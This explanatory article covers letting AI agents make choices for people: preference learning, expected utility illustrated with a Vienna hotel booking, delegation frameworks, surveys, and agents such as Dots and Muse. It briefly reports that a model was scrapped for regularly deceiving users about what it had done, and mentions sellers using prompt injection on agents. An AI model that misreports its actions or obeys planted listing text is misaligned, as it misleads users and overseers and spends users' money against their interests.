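# Letting AI agents choose for people: learning preferences, keeping control and earning trust

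## What it means to let an agent choose for you

A decision agent is software that makes a choice for its user and carries it out. It might book a room, switch an electricity contract, turn down an invitation or haggle over the price of a used bicycle. A recommender only ranks or suggests options, and a person picks one. Delegation means handing a choice, or part of one, to an agent within stated limits.

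To choose well for someone, an agent needs an estimate of what that person wants, a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and a rule for when to act and when to ask first. Statisticians, economists and researchers who study how people use computers have worked on these problems for decades, mostly with small systems built for one narrow task. The subject became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI and Meta each launched a general-purpose agent that can spend its user's money.

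### One hotel search, told twice

A traveller is going to a three-day conference in Vienna and needs a room for three nights. Suppose that only two facts about a hotel matter: the nightly price and the walking time to the venue in minutes. Three hotels have rooms left.

| Hotel | Nightly price | Walk to the venue |
|---|---|---|
| A | €110 | 25 minutes |
| B | €140 | 12 minutes |
| C | €180 | 4 minutes |

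Suppose the traveller opens a booking site that lists Hotel C first because most people who searched for that conference booked close to the venue. The traveller thinks €180 is absurd, scrolls down and takes Hotel A. The ranking was wrong for this person, but correcting the mistake took a few seconds.

Suppose the traveller types "book me somewhere near the conference" to an agent and goes back to work. The agent computes the same ranking, books the top entry and pays with the stored card. The same mistake now costs €70 a night, or €210 for the stay, and the traveller finds out from a confirmation email.

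The statistics are identical in both stories, but with the agent, nobody reads the list before the purchase. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from researchers at Spotify, describes the older arrangement as an implicit contract in which "recommender systems optimize, and users evaluate". One of its examples is a request for the cheapest nonstop flight to Tokyo plus a refundable hotel near Shibuya. An agent can parse the listings, check them against the request and pay without anyone seeing a ranked page.

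Letting an agent choose raises the standard that the software has to meet. A ranking is useful if a good hotel appears anywhere near the top, but an agent that books a single hotel is useful only if that hotel is good. The agent also needs to estimate how likely its top choice is to be wrong, which a booking site can mostly do without. Abdollahpouri and colleagues define "delegation confidence" as the likelihood that an action satisfies the user's preferences and constraints, and they want human oversight to return when it is low.

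### From a wish to a booking

Between the traveller's wish and the booking lies a chain:

what the user wants → what the user says or does → the model's estimate → the action

Many people have no settled view of what a shorter walk is worth until they see the prices. Abdollahpouri and colleagues distinguish preferences that a user can state in advance, such as a nonstop flight under a set price, from preferences that a person constructs while looking at the options, such as the right dress for a friend's wedding. An agent cannot learn a preference that the traveller has not yet formed, however carefully it listens.

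Instructions leave out part of what a person wants. A traveller who asks for a hotel "near the conference" may forget to mention their employer's limit on hotel bills because they take it for granted. Past behaviour is ambiguous too. If the traveller stayed two minutes from a venue last spring, they may dislike walking, or every other hotel may have been full.

Software could easily misread behaviour, as an experiment with a conference website illustrates. *Pros and Cons of Controllability* (Jameson and Schwarzkopf, 2002) studied a tool on the site of a 2001 research conference. Visitors built a personal list of talks, and the software suggested more based on 22 topics, which visitors could accept or reject. Eighteen participants tried one version that refreshed the suggestions automatically and another that waited for a click. On average, they accepted the same number of suggestions with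 both versions, and rejected the same number too. But they left many more suggestions unanswered with automatic refreshing, and the logs showed that the next refresh had often removed these. A model that counted unanswered suggestions as dislikes would have mostly recorded the effects of refresh timing rather than visitors' preferences.

Errors can also arise in the preference model, which predicts statistically which options a user would prefer. Its data may come largely from other people, such as business travellers whose firms pay for their trips. It may be based on too little data, such as three answers from the user. Its formula may also not fit the user's preferences. If it counts every extra minute of walking the same, it will misjudge the options for a traveller with a bad knee who can walk for ten minutes but not fifteen.

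An agent can make a bad booking even when its estimate is good. It may enter the wrong dates, or rely on a hotel listing that advertises a "4-minute" trip without saying that the trip is by taxi. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect sellers to tune their listings for agents, as websites once did for search engines, by inflating descriptions or using prompt injection (planting text that an agent will treat as an instruction). The agent may also give a false report of what it did. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

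All of these failures look the same to the traveller, who ends up with the wrong hotel, but they need very different remedies. Asking more questions helps when the model has too little evidence, but it won't fix a wrong date or a dishonest listing.

### Utility, belief and expected utility

Utility is a number that stands for how much a user values an option. Nobody can observe it directly, so the agent has to infer it. For the hotels, a simple version is

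u = −(p + w × m)

where p is the nightly price in euros, m is the walk in minutes, and w is the amount the traveller would pay per night to shorten the walk by one minute. The part in brackets acts as a total cost, with the nuisance of walking converted into money. If w is 1, Hotel A costs 110 + 25 = 135, against 152 for B and 184 for C, so A is best. If w is 4, Hotel B wins with 188. If w is 6, Hotel C wins with 204. All the agent's ignorance about this traveller has shrunk to one unknown number, which is convenient for an example and too neat for real people.

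A preference is a person's ranking of options, while a choice is an event, such as booking C last Tuesday. The traveller prefers B to C if B has the higher utility. Choices are evidence about preferences, but they also depend on what was available, what the person noticed and who was paying. For example, if the traveller books C on the company's money, the booking does not show that w is 6.

The agent cannot observe w, so it has to work with probabilities. A probability here is a degree of belief, or how strongly the evidence so far supports each possible value of w. It cannot be a frequency, because there is only one traveller with one value of w. Someone who gives "w is 6" a probability of 50% would consider an even-money bet on it fair, and a relevant answer from the traveller should change that probability.

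Expected utility puts the two ideas together. For each option, the agent takes the utility under each possibility, multiplies it by the probability of that possibility, and adds up the results. Suppose the evidence leaves two candidates, w = 1 and w = 6, at 50% each. In terms of total cost, where lower is better:

| Hotel | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 6 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 135 | 260 | 197.5 |
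| B | 152 | 212 | 182 |
| C | 184 | 204 | 194 |

The agent should book Hotel B. B is not the best hotel under either value of w, but it risks the smallest loss. It is worse than the best hotel by the equivalent of €17 a night if w is 1 and €8 if w is 6, while A could be worse by €56 and C by €49. An agent that settled on one value of w and then looked for the best hotel would never book B, which is the main reason to account for the uncertainty when making the decision.

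The best choice depends on the agent's beliefs as much as on the traveller's tastes. If the probability that w is 1 rises to 80%, the expected costs become 160 for A, 164 for B and 188 for C, and the agent should book A, even though the traveller's wishes have not changed.

### Earlier software that chose for people

Software has long made small choices for people. From around the turn of the century, email programs included spam filters that users could train by marking messages as junk. Such a filter decides, without asking, which messages its user will probably never see, and researchers have studied when people trust it. Learning thermostats went on sale around 2011. Research groups also built home-energy agents that adjusted heating to the price of electricity or picked a household's tariff, and tested some of them in people's homes. Each of these systems could act for its user, but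 only on one narrow task.

Recommenders developed separately. Abdollahpouri and colleagues trace their history from collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of similar people, through the Netflix Prize, a contest to reduce the error in predicted film ratings. Later systems learned from clicks, purchases and time spent on a page, and the most recent ones hold conversations. Recommenders came to cover almost everything for sale, but a person still inspected the results and made the decision.

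Agents built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, combine the wide coverage of recommenders with the ability of spam filters to act. They take requests in ordinary language and operate the same websites a person would. Travel was an early use. Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* reports that Google, with partners such as Expedia, Booking.com and Hilton, built hotel booking into AI Mode, its conversational search, a few weeks before Meta launched Muse.

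### Dots and Muse in December 2026

OpenAI announced its agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer. Users give a Dot goals and permission to do certain things alone, and they can add their own rules. A separate check runs before a Dot acts. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). At first, Dots were available only on a plan that costs 100 dollars a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to the 20-dollar plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

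Dots still leave some decisions to the user. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that US subscribers can pay through Wallet, which completes a purchase only with the user's approval, and that a new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect a task. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can handle smaller matters more freely. When Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a Dot, it declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule.

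Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, it reads email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays with the user's card. A separate system called Sentinel stands between Muse and the outside world. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Sensitive actions need approval, while lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised can proceed. Meta opened Muse in the EU on 7 December, and the first booking example in its *Meet Muse* (2026) is a ski weekend in the French Alps.

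The number of people who use Muse depends on what counts as use. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Heavy promotion probably helped. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). It also estimated seven-day retention among US users at 30%. Some weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад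 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). With 10 million accounts, that would be roughly 2.5 million daily users.

These counts include everyone who uses the agent for anything, even sorting email, so they are a poor measure of how many people let it choose and pay. Zuckerberg did say that more than a quarter of the engaged users who bought things through Muse had an average purchase above 200 dollars. For Dots, there is only an upper bound. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That is roughly how many people could use a Dot, and probably far fewer do.

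### Whose agent is it?

When one person (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), the agent can serve their own interests at the principal's expense, because the agent knows things that the principal cannot easily check. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The usual example is an estate agent who wants a quick sale. When the agent is software, the interests are those of the company that runs it.

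Muse has a free tier and no ads, and Meta says that nothing users tell Muse will reach its advertising systems. Meta plans to make money by taking a percentage of the purchases people make through Muse. Zuckerberg expects this to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps do, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

In the hotel example, such a fee, set at 10% of the room price, would earn the provider €14 a night from Hotel B and €18 from Hotel C. Moving the booking from B to C would bring the provider another €4 a night and, with the even beliefs used above, cost the traveller an expected €12. The traveller, who asked for somewhere near the conference and got a hotel four minutes away, would have no obvious reason to complain. This calculation shows the incentive such a fee would create, not that Muse steers anyone towards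 more expensive rooms. A flat subscription fee gives the provider no reason to prefer Hotel C, but the traveller would still need to know whether the provider earns anything else on the sale.

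## Deciding which choices to hand over

Even an agent with no stake in the sale should not make every choice. Reordering printer paper and planning a honeymoon both end in a purchase, but few people would treat them alike. Abdollahpouri and colleagues use these examples to introduce the "delegation spectrum", which sorts decisions by how much of each a person can safely leave to an agent.

They use three tests to place a decision on the spectrum. Preference specifiability is how fully the user can state what they want before seeing the options, so the nonstop flight under a set price passes and the dress for a friend's wedding fails. Outcome verifiability is how far someone can check the result against objective criteria. Software can confirm that a battery has the right voltage but not that a novel will move its reader. Stakes are how large the consequences are and whether the user can reverse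 them.

The results fall into three broad classes. In agent-led decisions, the user can state the preference, software can check the outcome and little is at stake, so the agent compares the options, decides and pays. In human-led decisions, the user decides and the agent at most filters the options. In hybrid decisions, the agent draws up a shortlist and may carry out routine steps, and the user picks from the shortlist.

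According to Abdollahpouri and colleagues, the agent's role should shrink as a decision does worse on any of the tests. Their ratings don't quite follow this rule. They give a morning news briefing and a family health-insurance plan the same medium marks for specifiability and verifiability, but rate the insurance as more delegable even though its stakes are much higher. A film for tonight and a dress for a summer wedding get identical marks but different levels of delegation. The ratings are illustrations in a position paper and aren't based on data, so the tests work better as questions to ask than as a formula.

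### Stakes and reversibility

Reversibility and stakes, which Abdollahpouri and colleagues combine, are worth separating because a user can often make a decision easier to reverse without lowering the stakes. Three nights at Hotel B in Vienna cost €420 with or without free cancellation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent books a hotel the traveller finds unacceptable, that the trouble of rebooking is as bad as losing €30, and that the replacement costs the same as the original. With free cancellation, the expected loss is 10% of €30, or €3. Without it, the traveller also loses the €420, and the expected loss is €45. Free cancellation is therefore worth up to €42 for the stay, or €14 a night, to a traveller who expects the agent to choose badly 10% of the time.

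This assumes that the traveller notices the mistake before the cancellation deadline. A right to cancel is little help if the user can only judge the outcome by experiencing it. A traveller can spot a wrong date in the confirmation email, but won't discover the noise from a nightclub under the bedroom window until the first night.

### What the person and the agent bring

The delegation spectrum describes the decision and says little about the person who faces it or the agent that would take it on. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, started from the person. Their framework has four factors:

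- **Motivation** is how much the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or considers it important.
- **Difficulty** covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task needs, and the person's confidence in human ability to do it.
- **Risk** covers the chance of failure, the harm it would do and whether someone must answer for it.
- **Trust** covers the machine's ability, its capacity to explain itself and whether it acts in the person's interests.

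Lubars and Tan surveyed about 1,000 people in the US on 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. Each person rated one task and chose among four arrangements: no AI, a human helped by AI, an AI helped by a human, or AI alone. No task had an average answer close to AI alone. Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for tasks people imagined doing themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would ask someone else to do. Risk and motivation did not correlate significantly with willingness to delegate after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons.

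The survey predates today's agents and collected only about five answers per task in each of its two versions. Still, one pair of tasks shows why motivation belongs in the framework. People rated a machine about as able to read bedtime stories to their child as to schedule an important business meeting (3.2 and 3.6 out of 5), and they saw less risk in the stories. But they wanted less AI involvement in the stories, rating them 1.8 on a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI alone), compared with 3 for the meeting. They were also far more likely to want to read the stories themselves than to schedule the meeting themselves.

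Under Abdollahpouri and colleagues' tests, the bedtime story would wrongly count as an agent-led task, because a parent can name the book, check that the agent read it, and lose little if it reads badly. The tests also leave out the agent's competence, yet even a simple flight booking is a poor task to delegate to an agent that muddles dates. Lubars and Tan address both problems, but they do not ask whether the person can state the preference or check the result. Someone may trust a very capable agent to buy the wedding outfit and still dislike what arrives.

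Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose which decisions suit an agent, while Lubars and Tan measured which tasks people want to give one. People can want to delegate a task that doesn't suit an agent, or refuse to delegate one that an agent would do well.

### A procedure, with three decisions scored

Putting the two frameworks together gives six questions to ask before handing over a choice:

1. Would the user lose something by not making this choice personally? If so, the agent should get only the chores around it.
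2. Can the user write the instruction before seeing the options?
3. What would show that the agent chose well, and who could check it?
4. What would the worst plausible mistake cost?
5. How much of that cost could the user recover, and until when?
6. How well does this particular agent do this kind of task?

The table below shows how three decisions might be assessed for someone who has a competent agent and doesn't want to make the choice personally. The ratings for specifiability, verifiability and stakes in the columns for paper and insurance come from Abdollahpouri and colleagues.

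| | Reorder printer paper | Book the Vienna hotel | Pick family health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user state the preference? | High | Medium: a price limit is easy, the value of a shorter walk is harder | Medium |
| Can someone check the result? | High | Medium: price and distance, but not noise | Medium |
| Stakes | Low | Medium: €420 for Hotel B | High |
| Can the user reverse it? | Usually, by returning the box | Until the deadline, with a flexible rate | Often only at the next enrolment period |
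| Class | Agent-led | Hybrid | Hybrid |

The hotel choice could move into the agent-led class if the traveller sets a maximum price and a maximum walk and requires free cancellation. The insurance choice is harder to move. An agent can work out what each plan would have cost the family last year and check that their doctors are covered, but the family should still pick from the shortlist because they may have to live with a mistake for a year.

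The question about writing the instruction is best answered with a trial, because people judge their own instructions badly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 US adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's choices, and another received only the instructions. The copy with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the person's later decisions, against 71% for the copy with the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Participants did no better than chance at picking the more accurate copy to act for them.

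Instructions written by an AI predicted people's decisions about as well as the choices did. So words could convey these preferences, but many people struggled to find the right ones. The gap was small, and choosing between lotteries is very different from choosing a hotel. Even so, a traveller can take a minute to test the instruction on three real hotels. "The cheapest room within 30 minutes" selects Hotel A, and if that looks wrong, the instruction is incomplete.

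### What people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults, conducted between April and July 2026. It covered 45 scenarios from everyday life and work, five in each of nine areas. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which produced 2,601 ratings and let the researchers compare the same person's answers across areas. The main question was how much of a task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

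Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37 and learning at 2.26. Household management and personal finance were both at about 2.1. Workplace tasks, physical health and creative work were all just under 2, and mental health was last at 1.51. People disagreed more about personal finance than its average suggests. It had the third-highest share of people who would hand over everything (17%) and the second-highest share who would hand over nothing (19%). Across all areas, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%.

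Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor related to this preference, holding constant the other factors, the area of life and the person's background. The table shows how much desired automation, on the scale from 0 to 4, changes when a factor rises by one point.

| Factor | Change in desired automation |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent for this task | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to take the lead in a team | +0.20 |
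| Having used AI for this task before (yes or no) | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.08 |
| Thinking the task needs human-AI collaboration | +0.01, not significant |
| Privacy concern | 0.00, not significant |

Trust had the strongest link to wanting an AI to do a task, as in Lubars and Tan's survey seven years earlier. But asking people whether they trust an AI to complete a task is close to asking whether they want it to do the task, so a strong link between the answers is unsurprising. The newer survey also cannot show which comes first, because someone who wants to be rid of a chore may talk themselves into trusting the agent.

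People worried about privacy, most of all in mental health and personal finance, where concern averaged 3.32 out of 5. The zero for privacy means that among people with the same trust in the agent and the same answers on the other factors, those more worried about privacy did not want less automation. If a fear of leaked bank details lowers trust, and lower trust makes people keep the task, the whole effect would show up under trust. The analysis also sets aside differences between areas of life, and privacy concerns varied a lot between those areas. The finding therefore doesn't give developers a reason to treat privacy as unimportant.

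Respondents were willing to pay only modest amounts, with a median of $10 for a one-off service and $5 for a monthly subscription. Nearly 30% of the one-off answers were zero. Respondents wanted the most automation for travel, but the median one-off price for it was only $5. People may like having an agent book their hotel but not value the service highly.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that "how much should the AI do?" combines several questions: how much of the work the AI performs (execution), how involved the person stays (collaboration), how much the AI directs the work (leadership), and who has the final say (authority). In the hotel example, the agent could carry out the whole search, ask the traveller about the walk, decide which neighbourhoods to consider, and still need the traveller's approval to pay. The survey supports separating at least execution from collaboration, because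 people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do less of the task.

There is less evidence on authority. It comes from a survey question that asked only people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for bounded autonomy in such answers, but respondents explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable ones. The question did not mention approval, so the share who want such a right is probably higher, though it is unknown by how much.

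Preferences at work look similar. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. On average, workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. The researchers also asked 52 AI experts to judge how much human involvement each task needed. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Travel agent was one of the occupations the experts thought AI could mostly handle alone.

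The experts judged the systems of early 2025, so the gap may well be wider today. But workers who were more worried about losing their jobs tended to want less automation, and a traveller booking a room doesn't have that reason to hold on to a task.

### What people do when they have the choice

All of these surveys asked about imagined agents, usually ones that work, so no respondent had to discover a wrong booking or spend time correcting it. Willingness to delegate also doesn't show that the agent would choose well.

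Answers also vary between polls. Riskified, a company that sells fraud protection to online shops, found that 70% of consumers were at least somewhat comfortable with an agent buying for them, according to Customer Experience Dive, but only 13% had had an AI complete a purchase. Russell's *Survey* describes another Riskified poll in which 55% were uncomfortable with the idea. In McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy*, 47% of the European consumers surveyed were uncomfortable letting AI manage recurring purchases automatically, even though the delegation spectrum treats such purchases, like printer paper, as the easiest to hand over.

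Sales figures can mislead too. Modern Retail (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout, which had let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Staff had noticed that users researched products there but did not buy them. This could show reluctance to let an AI handle purchases, although users still confirmed each order themselves. It could also reflect a shortage of shops. According to TechRound, few merchants were using the feature, and Shopify's president put the number of its merchants using AI tools at about a dozen.

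In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 undergraduates complete 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. Of these students, 23 had only the ordinary screens, 25 could also ask an AI assistant to do the work, and 25 had the assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

The students used the assistant as much for deleting records as for looking them up, even though deleting is riskier. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for each, compared with 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for updating them, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in messages. Some students used the assistant for task after task and others hardly at all, even in the group instructed to rely on it.

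Dizon and colleagues rightly call the result on risk inconclusive. A count of messages cannot show whether a request was careful or careless. The students also had little to lose by deleting a post from an application built for the experiment. People might behave differently if their own photographs were at stake.

Wheeler and colleagues found large differences between areas of life, but their tasks ranged from packing lists to emotional distress. The students differed from one another while doing clerical work in a single application, and personal habits are easier to see when tasks are that similar. One user's caution or enthusiasm does not show how the next user will want an agent to behave.

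The assistant saved no measurable time. Students with the instruction to rely on it averaged 5.7 clicks per task, against 10 for those without it, but all three groups took roughly 50 seconds. For small jobs, stating the request and checking the result can take as long as doing the job.

### Choices worth making oneself

Most reasons for making a choice oneself weaken as agents improve. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, and a record of good bookings should earn it more trust. But a person who enjoys choosing still has a reason to do it, however good the agent becomes.

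In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who feared a less exciting or fulfilling life wanted less automation. Shao and colleagues found in theirs that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and some welcomed help with the tedious parts of their work but refused it for making the content itself.

On average, worry about fulfilment has a small effect on how much automation people want. Going from no worry to extreme worry is associated with a drop of about 0.3 points in desired automation, while going from no trust to extreme trust is associated with a rise of about 1.9. But that average covers journals as well as subscription renewals, which few people find meaningful. The pleasure of choosing could still outweigh everything else for a particular person and choice.

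Enjoyment isn't the only reason to make a choice oneself. Some choices matter to other people because of who made them. A sister might like a birthday present chosen by an agent more than anything her brother would have picked, and still be disappointed to find out that he had spent no time on it. Other choices help people learn what they like. Someone who always lets an agent plan their trips may never discover which parts of a city they enjoy, and will then have less to tell the agent next time.

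How much to hand over depends on the person as well as the type of decision. Abdollahpouri and colleagues put honeymoon planning near the human-led end of the spectrum because it is hard to specify and verify, and the stakes are high. But one couple may enjoy working out a route through Japan, while another dreads planning and would gladly approve the first sensible itinerary. For the first couple, a good agent would check train times and opening days and leave the route to them.

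## Finding out what the user wants

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them, watching them or offering them comparisons. For the Vienna hotels, the agent has to estimate w, the most the user would pay, in euros per night, to make the walk one minute shorter.

Suppose the true value of w is 3. The total cost is then 185 for Hotel A, 176 for Hotel B and 192 for Hotel C, so the traveller likes B best, then A, then C. The agent knows none of this, and what it learns depends on how it asks the traveller.

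### One preference, six ways of asking

| Method | What the traveller might say or do | What the model learns | Effort for the user | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "A is a 7, B an 8, C a 6" | An order, and roughly how strong it is | One judgement per hotel | A 7 today may be a 6 tomorrow |
| Pairwise comparison | "B rather than A" | w is above 2.31 | A look at two hotels | Close calls come out almost at random |
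| Approve or deny | Approves Hotel A | A seems good enough | One tap | People approve things they haven't checked |
| Stated rule | "Under €150 and within 15 minutes" | Which hotels to exclude | Some thought in advance | The rule ignores exceptions |
| Open interview | "I'll be carrying a big poster" | Facts that the model had no place for | Several minutes | The question steers the answer |
| Past behaviour | Stayed two minutes from a venue last spring | What the traveller once chose | None | The choice had another cause |

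A few comparisons can narrow down w, the amount a traveller will pay to save a minute. Hotel B costs €30 more than A and saves 13 minutes, so a traveller who prefers B will pay at least 30/13, or €2.31, per minute. If they also prefer B to C, they won't pay €40 to save 8 minutes, so w is below 5. If they prefer A to C, they won't pay €70 to save 21 minutes, which lowers the upper limit to 3.33. If the formula fits and the answers are accurate, these three choices place w between 2.31 and 3.33. The ratings give the same order of hotels, but they don't show how many euros separate a 7 from an 8.

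The stated rule picks the right hotel from this list, but it would reject a €120 room with a 16-minute walk, which has a total cost of 168 and which this traveller would prefer to B. Rules are best for real limits, such as an employer's maximum or a need for step-free access, where no saving elsewhere makes up for breaking the limit.

A past booking can also narrow down w, but only if the agent knows which hotels the traveller turned down. If last spring's hotel cost €20 more than one ten minutes further away, the booking suggests that w is above 2. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that online shops often lack this kind of information, because they record which item a person clicked but not how the person would rank the others.

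It is easy to get users to approve a plan, but their approval is hard to interpret because they may also accept plans that don't meet their requirements. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people AI-written plans for everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or installing a smart lock. Each person saw one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. The half who were asked no questions beforehand accepted 61% of the correct plans unchanged and 39% of the flawed ones.

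Their refusals were just as ambiguous. For 26% of all the plans this group saw, people wrote a request that named the planted error. For 19% they asked in writing for something more to their taste, and for 16% they asked for information or an explanation. An agent that stores only "denied" would treat all of these as dislike. Participants did not have to live in the apartment, so they might have checked less carefully than people whose own money is at stake.

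No single method of learning preferences works best for everyone. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an AI made better predictions from people's choices than from their written instructions for about half the participants. The instructions worked better for a quarter, and there was no difference for the rest. People were poor at guessing which group they belonged to, so it makes sense for an agent to collect a few choices and some written instructions from each person.

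### Answers made up on the spot

Some inconsistency in people's choices is random. The difference between hotels A and B is worth only €9 a night to this traveller, who might pick either one when tired. A statistical model can allow for this by giving every answer some probability of being a mistake.

Other inconsistencies follow a pattern, and more data of the same kind won't average them away. Lichtenstein and Slovic had 261 male undergraduates choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately (*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, 1971). One bet in each pair was more likely to win and the other offered a larger prize, for example a 90% chance of €10 against a 10% chance of €90. People who chose the bet with the better odds often put a higher price on the other one. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also by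 Lichtenstein and Slovic, reported the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, so the prize dominates the result. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The same could happen when an agent asks about hotels. "Which would you rather have?" and "What is the most you would pay for each?" may produce different rankings, even though both seem to measure the same preference, and it isn't obvious which ranking the agent should trust.

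Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking and build one when asked, from whatever seems relevant at the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about training language models on people's judgements, applies this argument and cites a well-known framing effect, in which people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. A hotel listing can have the same effect by describing the same journey as "only 12 minutes away" or "a 24-minute round trip".

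The order in which options are presented also affects what people choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason.

Wu also tested how well people keep track of their own choices. Fifty participants repeatedly picked the better of two AI-written answers and then explained why. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the rejected answer and labelled it as their choice. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. The texts were unfamiliar and the choices had no consequences, so a traveller would probably notice a swap between a €140 room and a €180 one. People could more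 easily miss an error in a vaguer claim. If an agent writes "you prefer quiet hotels" and asks for confirmation, a yes may be very weak evidence that the user does.

People also lack preferences about things they haven't tried. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines experiences that bundle several qualities together. A traveller who has only stayed in hotels that are both central and luxurious can't tell which quality made the stays pleasant, and another such hotel won't help them find out.

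*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* still accepts that a model can reasonably learn a weak preference if someone picks one option over another in 75% of contexts. In practice, an agent should ask an important question in two forms and trust the answers less if they disagree.

### What people click and what they endorse

Learning from behaviour avoids the problems of wording, but people may do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, but the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it.

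One model describes a person scrolling through videos or posts. The person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and in this model the reflective side's wishes count as the real preferences. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. If the item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability p, the person continues whatever the reflective side wants.

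If q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the person wants five items on average, and impulse adds one more, for a session of six. Better content that raises q to 0.9 would lengthen the average session to eleven items, of which the person wants ten. More compulsive content that raises p to about 0.86 would also lengthen it to eleven, but the person would still want only five. A platform that measures session length would count both changes as the same improvement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform cares only about its users' happiness, so it makes this mistake without any conflict of interest.

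What people engage with on social media can differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a newest-first feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, though it may also have favoured posts that agreed with their views. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. The participants blamed feeds that put engagement above quality. The researchers recruited only people with this gap, so the study cannot show how common it is.

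Stated interests are incomplete rather than wrong. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 people said they liked with the ones they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was one they had said they liked. But on average, only 23% of the categories on either a person's stated list or their list of top clicked categories were on both.

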